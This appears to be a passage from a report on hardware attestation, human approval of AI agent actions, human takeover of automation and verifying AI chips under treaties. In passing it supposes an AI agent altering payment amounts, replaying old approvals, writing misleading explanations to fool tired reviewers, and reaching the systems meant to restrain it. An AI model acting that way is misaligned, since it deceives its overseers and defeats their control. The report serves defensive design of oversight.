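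The security key is perhaps the most surprising failure, because it holds an attested key that nobody can extract. It works well for logging in, where the person only has to show that they are present, but not for approving a payment, where they must also agree to its content.

According to Breckenridge and colleagues, a service that trusts Duo to check devices and report honestly could get the strong guarantee on Android. But the service could not verify this itself, and it would have nothing to show an outside auditor.

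### How Countersign works

Countersign is the prototype that Breckenridge and colleagues built to show that an ordinary phone can provide strong I-HITL. On Android, enrolment works as follows:

1. The service sends the phone a fresh challenge.
2. The app asks the phone's secure hardware to generate a signing key. The private half never leaves that hardware, which will sign only after a fingerprint or face check.
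3. The phone returns the public key with certificates that lead to Google's root key. They state where the private key is, which app created it, and what check each use requires.
4. The app also obtains a signed verdict from Play Integrity, a Google service. The verdict covers whether the app is the genuine one and whether the phone's operating system is unmodified and recently patched.
5. The service checks all this evidence against its challenge and stores the public key.

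When an action needs approval, the remaining steps are:

6. The service sends the text of the action, which the app displays. The app blocks other programs from drawing over its window and confirms that nothing is covering it.
7. The person reads the text and presents a fingerprint or face. The sensor sends its reading straight to the secure hardware, so other software cannot imitate it.
8. The hardware signs the exact text that the app displayed.
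9. The service verifies the signature with the stored key, checks a new Play Integrity verdict, and carries out the action.

If the agent changes "$4,000" to "$40,000" on the way to the phone, the reviewer sees the larger sum and either signs or refuses it. If the agent changes the text after the reviewer signs, the signature no longer matches. The protocol does not guard against replay, so the service has to include a nonce in the text to prevent the agent from reusing an old approval.

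The prototype consists of three apps, for Android, iOS and Ledger's wallets, and a server program written in Python. Breckenridge and colleagues tested the whole process on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex, and published the code. The tests show that existing hardware can supply the evidence. The researchers did not study how people use the prototype, so the tests do not show whether reviewers would notice a wrong sum on the screen.

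The Ledger version requires trusting fewer components. The wallet's secure chip runs the app and controls the Flex's touchscreen directly, so the guarantee does not depend on a phone's operating system. To sign, the user holds a finger on the Flex's screen or presses two buttons on the Nano X. But someone has to buy the wallet and carry it, and Ledger's own apps do not provide this function.

### What phones cannot yet prove

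A phone's secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at the time. The operating system and the app have to link the match to what was displayed, so someone who took over the operating system could display one payment and have the hardware sign another.

Android once had a feature that removed this weakness. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes a prompt that the phone's trusted execution environment displays, so the approval stays reliable even if an attacker has compromised Android. According to the notice in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, the feature was dropped because each phone maker had to maintain its own display code inside the protected environment, which was expensive, and because few app developers used it. The notice still describes the more common alternatives as less secure.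 Breckenridge and colleagues want the feature back, with an equivalent on iPhones.

The iPhone version has further gaps. Apple's attestation confirms that a genuine app is running on a genuine device, but it does not show whether someone has jailbroken the phone (removed its built-in software restrictions). It also does not certify that the signing key requires a face or fingerprint check, so the service has to rely on the app's own report. Countersign achieves the strong version on an iPhone only if the operating system is intact.

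The evidence also becomes outdated, as it does on servers. On Android, the service requests a new verdict for every approval, but the verdict is based on measurements from the phone's last start-up. On an iPhone, Apple issues the attestation once, at enrolment, so a later compromise does not invalidate it.

A reviewer who loses their phone cannot restore the key and has to enrol a new one. Breckenridge and colleagues chose this deliberately, since any way of exporting the key would also let its owner give it to an agent. An organisation that relies on Countersign should therefore enrol several reviewers before an attestation fails, because attackers may be trying to enrol their own devices after a failure.

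Attestation shows that a phone is genuine but not that it belongs to the bank's reviewer, so an attacker could still enroll a genuine phone. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft standard submitted to the IETF, makes the same distinction. A receipt proves that an enrolled key signed an exact action, while a directory authority vouches for whose key it is. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest enrolling the device from a session that the person opened before the agent gained control, or having the device collect biometric information for the service.

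### A fallback that depends on attestation

Countersign thus relies on hardware attestation again. The bank turns to a reviewer because it cannot verify the agent's server, and verifying the reviewer's phone lets it trust the answer. The phone is now the attester, Google signs the evidence, and the payment system has to check that evidence and decide what to do.

The arrangement is circular only if the two checks rest on the same assumption. A server's evidence might depend on trusting Intel and a phone's on trusting Google, in which case the bank has replaced one assumption with another. This can be an improvement, because the phone runs a short approval app rather than a large AI system, the reviewer carries it, and the bank can choose its make. But every assumption in the chain still has to hold.

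The phone's check has the same possible outcomes as the server's. If it visibly fails, the payment system has no valid approval and should hold or refuse the payment. Accepting approval by text message instead would reduce the protection to that of a text message, and many push-approval apps are weakened this way. If an attacker forges the phone's attestation, the payment goes through and nobody is warned.

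A forged approval also harms the reviewer, because the bank's records would contain what looks like proof that the reviewer said yes. The strong version is supposed to stop people from falsely blaming an agent, but this would also make it hard for a reviewer to convince anyone that an attacker had forged the approval. Investigators should treat such a signature as evidence that depends on the phone's hardware, and keep the attestation that came with it.

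The problem is harder inside the data centres that run the most capable models, where an agent may be able to reach the systems meant to restrain it. Breckenridge and colleagues do not resolve this case, but they suggest starting with a local service, perhaps inside a hardware enclave, and a trusted device, both out of the agent's reach. The enclave would need attestation too. If it ran on the same processor as the agent, a flaw in that processor could disable both the service that requires human approval and the check that should have triggered it.

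### When the two failures are independent

Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval's independence depends on where it comes from, not on its type. A passkey (a cryptographic login key) on the user's phone counts as a separate factor, but one on the agent's own computer provides no independence.

Their tests also give a reason not to buy extra hardware automatically, because a second device added nothing measurable over a confirmation prompt that trusted code drew on the agent's own machine. However, the approvers were simulations and language models, not people. The result also applies only while that code remains trustworthy. Kodathala and colleagues say the prompt loses its independence if the machine is taken over, which the bank has to consider after a failed attestation.

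Different brands do not guarantee independence either. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) revealed a flaw in a software library from the chip maker Infineon. The library's keys for RSA, a common signature and encryption method, had a hidden structure that let anyone who knew the public key calculate the private one without touching the device. For the common 2,048-bit length, this cost at most about $40,000. The library had been in security-certified products since at least 2012, and Infineon's chips were in trusted-boot hardware and in other companies' authentication and signature tokens.

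INCIBE's *CVE-2017-15361* (2017), an entry in a public list of vulnerabilities, lists two affected products that an organisation might well have used together. One is BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, on computers with an older type of TPM. The other is the YubiKey 4, a personal security key, when it generated keys for signing and encrypting email. A company could have bought its laptops and its employees' tokens from different suppliers and still had the same flaw in both. Tokens that used the login standard FIDO U2F were unaffected because that standard allows only a different kind of cryptography.

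So the bank has to compare the whole chain behind each device. Some pairings illustrate what it might find:

| Server hardware | Approver's device | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's own chips | iPhone | The maker and the Secure Enclave, which protects keys in both |
| Intel processor with Google's Titan chip | Android phone | Google, which makes Titan and signs the phone's certificates |
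| Intel processor with Google's Titan chip | Ledger wallet | No root of trust, but possibly a supplier or a software library |

The first row is hypothetical, because Apple offers no way for a person to approve a server that fails attestation. Apple builds its servers with the same hardware security technologies as the iPhone, so a flaw in those technologies could affect both. In the second row, Titan and the phone's secure hardware are different components, so a fault in one need not affect the other. But a stolen Google signing key or a government order to Google might affect both.

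A technician who can attach a device like DDRop to a server has no access to the reviewer's phone, because the reviewer keeps it. That advantage disappears if one administrator's account can install software on both the server and the phone.

The value of independence also depends on how the organisation combines the two checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1% chance of being able to forge the server's attestation and the same chance of being able to forge the reviewer's approval. In the last column, half of each risk comes from a single flaw that breaks both checks.

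| Rule | Attacker must forge | Success if independent | Success with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse whenever attestation fails | The attestation | 1% | 1% |
| Let approval replace a failed attestation | Either one | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| Always require both | Both | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Letting an approval replace a failed check nearly doubles the attacker's chance compared with automatic refusal, because it adds another way in. Making the approval independent of the check slightly increases that chance. If the bank requires both the check and an approval, independence reduces the attacker's chance by a factor of 50, but a person then has to approve every payment. Zabolotnii's rule that an approval cannot by itself clear a failed gate is a reasonable compromise.

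Independence also matters when a person's device replaces the server's check during an outage. If the 1% figures are how often each system is unavailable, a reviewer with an independent device would be unable to respond 1% of the time when the server's check was down. With half the risk shared, that rises to about 50%. Countersign's phone versions need Google's or Apple's servers to issue attestations, so a bank whose server verification depends on the same company could lose the server's check and the phone approvals at once. A Ledger wallet, by contrast, needs its maker's root key only during factory setup.

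For a payment large enough to justify the delay, the reviewer can avoid relying on the chips by approving it in person at the payments office. The staff would need to recognise the reviewer and enter the payment on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

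## What happened when machines handed control back to people

There is almost no record of AI agents failing attestation and passing decisions to people, but other machines have been handing control back for decades. The closest precedent is BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, which relies on the same kind of boot measurements as attestation and requires a person to step in when they change. Handovers in airliners and automated cars do not involve attestation, but they show how well people cope with taking control at short notice.

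### How BitLocker falls back on a person

BitLocker uses the TPM to protect the key to the encrypted drive. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* describes the usual arrangement, which works roughly like this:

1. When someone turns BitLocker on, Windows "seals" the key. The TPM will then release it only if certain registers hold the expected values.
2. At every start-up, the firmware measures the boot software into those registers.
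3. If the values match, the TPM releases the key and the user signs in as normal.
4. If they do not match, the drive stays locked and the screen asks for a recovery password, a 48-digit number.

In the toy example, a key sealed to 570 would stay locked on the machine with the altered kernel, whose register holds 895.

In sealing, the TPM compares the measurements itself, whereas remote attestation sends evidence to a distant verifier. But both use the same kind of measurements, and sealing fails closed, with only a person able to override it.

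BitLocker's protection depends on which registers it uses. By default, it relies on register 7, which records the state of Secure Boot, a feature that lets only trusted boot software run. It also uses register 11 to stop an attacker who leaves the firmware unchanged but starts a different operating system to request the key from the TPM. Windows seals the key while register 11 is at 0, and the boot manager changes it to 1 before starting any operating system, so the value no longer matches when the attacker's system requests the key.

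When a machine enters BitLocker recovery, the person at the keyboard can unlock the drive with the recovery password, without judging whether the machine is safe. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* warns that anyone who has the password can read everything on the drive. Microsoft recommends finding out why the machine entered recovery, but the drive unlocks whether or not anyone does, and an employee who wants to get back to work has little reason to investigate first.

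Many of the events that Microsoft lists as causing BitLocker to ask for a password are harmless, such as docking a laptop, upgrading the firmware or putting the disc drive ahead of the hard drive in the boot order. A thief who tampers with the boot software triggers the same request. BitLocker therefore checks that somebody has authority over the data, and that person has to work out what caused the request.

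Administrators can prevent some false alarms by suspending BitLocker before a planned change. The drive stays encrypted, and when protection resumes, Windows reseals the key to the new values without anyone needing the password. The bank in the earlier example could similarly add a new version of its payment agent to the reference values before installing it.

### Millions of repairs at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its Windows software. The software expected 20 input fields, but the file supplied 21. The mismatch made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

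BitLocker became a problem only during the repair, and no boot measurement caused the crash. In the manual repair described in Microsoft's *KB5042421*, someone switches the machine off and on, restarts it in safe mode (a reduced version of Windows), finds and deletes the bad file, and restarts it again. The machine might ask for its BitLocker recovery key before it enters safe mode. Each machine has its own key, which Microsoft suggests looking up on a phone.

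TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage itself made it hard for some organisations to get their BitLocker keys. A company that kept them on Windows servers might have found those servers down too. The human fallback then depends on the equipment it is supposed to restore. A similar problem arises when an approver's phone shares a root of trust with the failed server.

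CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed still needed repair. More than 97% of its Windows installations were online by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within normal weekly variation. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still down on 24 July was probably well above 3%.

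Some of the repair work was automated. Microsoft released a USB tool to speed up the manual steps, CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and some machines recovered after several restarts. This probably mattered because so many devices were affected. If each of the 8.5 million devices had needed 15 minutes of someone's attention (an invented figure), the total would have been about 2.1 million hours, or a full year's work for more than 1,000 people.

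Delays of this kind can also affect hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to identify nearly 1,100 disrupted services at 759 hospitals. About 58% of these services were non-clinical or impossible to categorise. The method detects services that were unreachable during the outage, but does not measure how many patients were harmed.

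Miller (2024) concludes in *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage* that organisations without a plan for BitLocker recovery faced expensive manual repairs on many machines. Zabolotnii's rule, under which an action waits or stops if no reviewer is available, would not have helped them, because the harm came from their machines having already stopped.

Microsoft has since built quick machine recovery, which reached public testing in March 2025, according to Riddhi_Ameser (2025), in *Get started with quick machine recovery in Windows*. It lets a Windows machine that cannot start connect to the internet and look for a fix that Microsoft has published. But each machine has its own BitLocker recovery key, and Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, expects that these keys will still require someone to deal with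 individual PCs.

An organisation that runs thousands of attested AI servers could face a similar rush if a single missing reference value made them all fail attestation at once. Letting the reviewer make one decision for the whole group, such as approving the new reference value after testing it, would help.

### Certificates that expired quietly

In 2026 some of the certificates behind Secure Boot expired. Unlike measured boot, Secure Boot refuses to run boot software unless its signature traces back to a certificate stored in the firmware. Windows machines had relied on the same set of Microsoft certificates since 2011. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives three expiry dates:

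| Date in 2026 | What the certificate signs |
|---|---|
| 24 June | Changes to the lists of trusted and revoked boot software |
| 27 June | Boot software from other companies |
| 19 October | The Windows boot loader |

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a machine with expired certificates will start normally and keep installing ordinary updates. It will no longer receive new protections for the boot process, such as fixes for newly discovered flaws or additions to the list of revoked software. Microsoft wrote this in February, before the first expiry date, so it describes how the system was designed to behave rather than what happened.

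Out-of-date machines are an awkward case for a human fallback because their protection weakens over time without any check visibly failing. Users see no reason to stop, and an attacker may later exploit a flaw that an up-to-date machine would have blocked. An organisation can find these machines only by looking for them.

Replacing the certificates triggered some requests for recovery keys. Microsoft warned in its notes for a Windows update, *April 14, 2026—KB5083769 (OS Builds 26200.8246 and 26100.8246)* (2026), that some machines might ask for a key at the next restart. The fault occurred only when five conditions were met at once. Roughly, an administrator had set BitLocker to rely on register 7, Windows reported that this was not possible on that machine, and the machine was ready to switch to a boot manager signed with the new certificate.

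Microsoft expected a limited number of cases, mostly on IT-managed machines, and only one request per machine. The same update fixed a separate fault that could send machines into BitLocker recovery after Secure Boot updates. In both cases, legitimate security maintenance triggered a safeguard meant for tampering.

The later fix prevents machines with the faulty setting from installing the new boot manager. Nobody has to enter a key, but the machines stay on the old boot manager until an administrator changes the setting. Windows records the problem in its event log, which somebody has to read and which is easier to miss than a key prompt.

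### Air France 447

A BitLocker user locked out of a drive only has to enter a recovery key, whereas the crew of Air France flight 447 had to work out what was wrong while flying the aircraft after the automation handed over control.

An Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The final report by France's air accident investigator, the BEA, published in July 2012, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed with one another, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode that did not automatically prevent a stall (a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle).

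The captain had left the cockpit for a scheduled rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The main events, in Coordinated Universal Time, were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and one co-pilot takes the controls |
| 02:10:16 | The other co-pilot remarks that they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
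| About 02:11:40 | The captain returns, and the warning stops soon afterwards |
| 02:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The whole sequence lasted 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The bad airspeed readings that set it off lasted about a minute at most.

The autopilot detected that its inputs were inconsistent and, as designed, handed control to qualified pilots who were already in their seats. The pilots noticed within seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. There was a procedure for this situation, based on holding known pitch and thrust settings, but the BEA found that the crew never connected it with the lost readings.

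The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. As it fell, he continued to make mainly nose-up inputs, although recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. According to the BEA, the crew never diagnosed the stall, even though the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The stall warning may have added to the confusion. At very low measured speeds, the system treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid, and the warning stopped even though the stall was getting worse. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so lowering the nose seemed to set it off.

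The BEA also criticised the training, because neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. This problem is common with automation that works well, since its operators get little practice and then have to take over in unusual conditions. Crews of similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings before and landed safely, so the handover didn't make the accident inevitable, but having a qualified crew present was not enough to prevent it.

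A reviewer at a bank has more time than a pilot and can usually leave a payment on hold, but otherwise faces a similar problem. A "register mismatch" alarm is as unhelpful to a reviewer who has never seen one as a sudden loss of airspeed was to the co-pilots. A bank could stage false mismatches so that reviewers practise tracing them to their cause, and show the procedure on the same screen as the alarm.

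### Ten seconds to take the wheel

Designers of automated cars have to decide how long a person needs to take over. UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates on suitable roads while the driver may attend to something else. It took effect in 2021 and originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

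When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a "transition demand", a warning that the driver must take control. Unlike Air France 447's autopilot, it keeps driving in the meantime. The main timings are:

| Situation | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| The driver seems unavailable, for example asleep | The car warns at once and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds if the driver does not react |
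| A transition demand has begun | The car strengthens the warning within 4 seconds |
| The driver does not take over | The car may begin a fallback manoeuvre 10 seconds after the demand at the earliest |
| The car has a severe fault | It may begin the manoeuvre immediately |

In the fallback manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car travels about 167 metres in ten seconds at a constant 60 km/h, and about 361 metres at 130 km/h. It must be able to drive safely over that distance after signalling for help.

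Experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers to react. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. On average, drivers first acted about 2.7 seconds after they needed to take over, but averages from individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something that took their eyes off the road. They reacted faster in urgent situations, when the warning used sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

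Most of these studies used simulators, where participants know that researchers are watching and that something is likely to happen. A driver who has had months of uneventful trips may well be slower to take back control. The average also hides the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety because a rule has to work for them too.

After touching the controls, a driver also needs time to take over fully. *Transition to manual* (2014), a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again when the car handed back control because they had been looking away. Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond, which does not include the time needed to regain full command of the car.

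The regulation treats a missing response as an expected event and has the car stop without human help. It also requires the car to check throughout the trip that the driver is available, not only in an emergency. Designers of AI agents could copy both features, but they would need an equivalent of stopping the car. This is easy for a payment, since the money can stay where it is. But if an agent stopped suddenly while moving a hospital's records to a new system, it could leave both the old and new systems incomplete, so the designers would have to prepare safe stopping points.

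### How often reviewers miss errors

People who review AI systems rarely have only seconds to respond. Their difficulty is staying attentive when nearly every case they see is harmless.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a task that resembles screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They missed more because they had got used to answering "no", not because the tools were harder to see.

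In the earlier illustration, about one alarm in 1,000 was real, so real alarms were ten times rarer than the tools in the hardest version of this experiment. Reviewing an attestation failure is a different task from searching a picture, so the 30% figure does not apply directly. But it is a reason to doubt any catch rate measured in a test where half the cases were attacks.

How people respond to alerts depends on how many they get, as well as how often the alerts are real. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined reminders that a medical records system showed to primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. Reviewers who get the same unexplained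 mismatch every morning will probably become less responsive in a similar way.

Automation bias affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
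|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The columns cover different mammograms, so some of the gap may reflect harder cases. Still, the very experienced readers did hardly better than the others when the suggestion was right, but about twice as well when it was wrong. Experience therefore mattered most in the cases human review is meant to catch, although even the very experienced readers got most of those cases wrong.

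A reviewer who gets a failed attestation has one advantage over the radiologists, because the machine is reporting a problem instead of giving a reassuring answer. That advantage disappears if the agent also writes the explanation, because a manipulated agent could blame the mismatch on a routine update and a tired reviewer might accept it. The explanation should come from a source the agent cannot edit, such as the software vendor.

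There is less evidence about people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching for problems. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but the figures do not show how many mistakes they missed.

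Human review sometimes works. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in 2026 in which a human reviewer caught a change that an AI agent tried to make. One success cannot establish a catch rate, since nobody knows how many similar changes reviewers let through.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research on AI agents up to the end of August 2026. Zhu and Cai caution against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control." They find stronger evidence for what agents can reach and operate than for anyone's ability to verify the agents' work or recover from their errors. They want developers to give agents more power only where evidence supports several conditions, including reliable failure detection, safe recovery and human control.

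### Testing reviewers with planted errors

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, lets an organisation count human oversight as a safeguard only after testing it. The test must use a realistic workload and include "seeded" errors, which are mistakes that the testers plant among ordinary cases.

The test measures how many errors people catch, how often they intervene wrongly, how much they defer to the machine, how heavy their workload is, how quickly they escalate a problem and whether they have the power to act. If a reviewer cannot block or reverse an action, the claim that oversight works counts as refuted, however alert the reviewer is. Where the possible harm is serious or irreversible, a team's measurements of its own reviewers are not enough.

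A tester at the bank might slip altered payment requests into the reviewer's queue, with attestation failures that look like the usual false alarms. Another control would have to stop any planted payment that the reviewer approved, to keep the exercise safe.

Catching every planted error in a small test proves less than it seems to. If a reviewer catches all *n* planted errors, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

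1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Srivastava gives how many flawless trials this formula requires. The last column, added for this report, assumes a reviewer handles 100 alarms a day, two of which are planted.

| To show a miss rate below | Planted errors, all caught | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About 15 days |
| 1% | 299 | About 150 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | More than 4 years |

The first row works because someone who misses 10% of errors would catch 29 in a row only about 4.7% of the time (0.9^29). The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and typical of real work.

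Planting more errors would shorten the test but make errors less rare, and the luggage experiment suggests that reviewers would then do better than they do in ordinary work. Even two planted errors a day is 20 times the rate of real attacks in the earlier illustration. A bank could finish sooner by pooling results from several reviewers, although it would then learn only their average. It could realistically discover that its reviewers miss a fifth of attacks, but it would struggle to show that they miss fewer than one in 1,000.

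Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of errors and another misses 20%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 2%. But if they find the same cases difficult, they could both miss as many as 10%, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Srivastava recommends allowing for anything from 0 to 10% unless a test has shown that the two fail independently. Two employees who read the same misleading explanation on the same screen probably don't fail independently.

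Noticing a problem is also only the first of three steps. The reviewer must then act in time, and the action must contain the damage. Srivastava multiplies the three chances:

d × t × c

The chance that a reviewer stops a failure is *d* × *t* × *c*, where *d* is the chance of detecting the failure, *t* is the chance of acting in time once it is detected, and *c* is the chance that a timely action contains it. If each is 90%, the reviewer stops about 73% of failures. If a reviewer spots every bad payment but always an hour after the money has gone, *t* is zero and the reviewer stops none of them. The pilots of Air France 447 noticed the loss of airspeed almost at once, so they would have scored well on a test that measured only detection.

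If alarms arrive faster than people can review them, the framework by default requires the organisation to refer the matter to a higher authority, because an alarm nobody has examined does not count as monitored. After an outage like CrowdStrike's, that authority would have to decide whether to bring in more people, accept a longer shutdown or approve a repair for many machines at once.

R-BED is a specification, and Srivastava states that nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions. Its worked example uses invented data. Tests with planted errors are expensive and open to gaming. For instance, reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases if the testers always use the same few suppliers. The bank would have to keep changing the cases and repeat the test whenever the agent, the alarm screen or the reviewers' workload changed.

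## Verifying AI chips between rival states

Two rival states that agree to limit AI development can't check each other's servers as easily as a bank can inspect its own. Each state's servers are in its own territory, and each may have strong reasons to cheat. Attestation could help by giving both governments signed evidence from the chips. But a state that owns the building can carry out the physical attacks described earlier, and the chips' maker usually answers to one of the two governments.

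### Declaring what the chips do

Suppose the two states ban any training run above 10^24 operations unless both approve it. The figure comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours such limits. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers how operators might show that they comply.

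The model is nuclear safeguards, under which states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its inspectors check the declarations. An AI company would instead declare its workloads. A single entry in its log might come about like this:

1. The operator runs an approved model inside a confidential virtual machine.
2. Software in that machine records the time, the model, the input and the output, with hashes in place of anything private.
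3. The other state's verifier checks the machine's attestation to confirm that approved software wrote the entry.

The verifier does much the same job as the phone of someone using a private AI service, and it can also check the server without seeing other users' data. The hashes prevent the operator from later changing what it reported, as a hash did for the payment record of the bank's agent. Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment.

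Gloria Z divides the remaining work into three questions, and attestation helps much more with the first two than with the third:

| The declarations must be | What outsiders have to establish | What attestation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The workload used this model and this much computing | Good evidence, if measured software writes the log |
| Compliant | The agreement allows the model, and the required safeguards ran | Good evidence of which model and safeguards ran |
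| Complete | No other workloads ran | Very little |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways that verification could be incomplete. A known data centre might run undeclared work, or a state might hide a whole data centre. They suggest looking for hidden data centres with satellite images, information from suppliers and intelligence work, none of which depends on attestation.

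### Why one attested machine says little about the building

An attestation covers one virtual machine. The hypervisor can start a second one on the same hardware with a different model and no log. The first cannot detect the second because the hardware isolates them from each other. In the toy example, the inspectors would receive a fresh, genuine quote for 570 while the second machine's register held 895, and they would not know the second machine existed.

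The hidden share can be small. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, that secretly diverts 1% of its capacity:

- 1% of 10,000 GPUs = 100 GPUs
- 100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second
- 10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

All that time, the operator could present valid attestations that seemed to account for every chip. A larger diversion would reach the limit sooner:

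| Hidden share | GPUs | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | More than 3 years |
| 1% | 100 | 116 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100% | 10,000 | 28 hours |

These times assume that every GPU runs at full speed. Real training runs lose much of that speed while chips wait for data, and at 40% efficiency the 1% case would take about 289 days. But a state could cut that to about 29 days by diverting 1% of the computing power at each of ten such data centres and combining it.

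Inspectors could demand an attestation from every chip, but that would be enough to verify a state's chips only if they also had a complete list of them and knew what each one did between attestations.

### What the Oxford report proposes

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that training across many small sites will work almost as well as training in one place, that better algorithms will get far more out of the same hardware, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will run secret work on machines that need checking. They are much less hopeful about verifying AI in weapons and other mobile devices,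 because states are unlikely to accept detailed checks on them.

States probably could not rely on new verification circuits inside AI chips. These chips are among the most complex objects anyone makes, their designs are closely guarded, and companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei might have to cooperate. A rival could not confirm that a new circuit had no hidden second purpose, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Even with an acceptable design, it would take years for chips containing the circuit to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

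The keys in existing chips raise a similar problem. Gloria Z points out that a chip maker that can certify keys could forge attestations, just as a thief with a stolen key could. A Chinese inspector who accepts an American maker's certificates is therefore trusting a company that answers to the US government, and an American inspector would have the same worry about Huawei.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to obtain the evidence. The first uses the confidential computing features that some leading AI chips already have. The second takes its evidence from the network, so it suits states that do not trust those features. It would work roughly as follows:

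1. Both states inspect the data centre and confirm that all its traffic passes through network hardware they have checked. Continuous monitoring guards against later changes.
2. As the AI chips exchange data, the network hardware produces commitments to all of the traffic.
3. The two states jointly build and secure a neutral data centre, which exists only to run checks.
4. The operator sends the real data there in encrypted form, and the neutral machines confirm that it matches the commitments.
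5. The other state supplies secret tests, which the machines run on the data.
6. Both states see the results, but neither sees the other's secrets.

A large training run almost has to use a network of servers, because the eight GPUs in a typical AI server would need nearly four years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations alone. Network hardware also has a narrower function than an AI chip and does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could make it together in an older chip factory.

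Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy devices of this general kind in as little as several months, but they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of committing to all traffic at scale are unknown. Baker and colleagues write that the strongest network monitors need redesigned hardware next to the AI chips, and that operators will probably be able to evade both on-chip and off-chip checks until researchers make substantial progress. Their caution seems justified, because nobody has yet shown that either approach works across a large data centre. If both worked at that scale, states could use them together, and a cheater would have to defeat two different roots of trust.

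The Oxford plan also allows for a human fallback. Negotiators would have to decide whether automated checks are enough, whether people must judge every case, or whether people should step in only in the rare cases when the automated results are ambiguous. In the last case, both governments would have to accept the person who decides, because a reviewer who worked for one side would require the other to trust its rival, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

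### Reconstructing what happened

When evidence is missing or does not match, an agreement could provide for several responses. Only one of them stops the chips:

| Response | Who acts | What the chips do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and recomputation | Inspectors | Keep running |
| Power and network monitoring | Instruments, then inspectors | Keep running |
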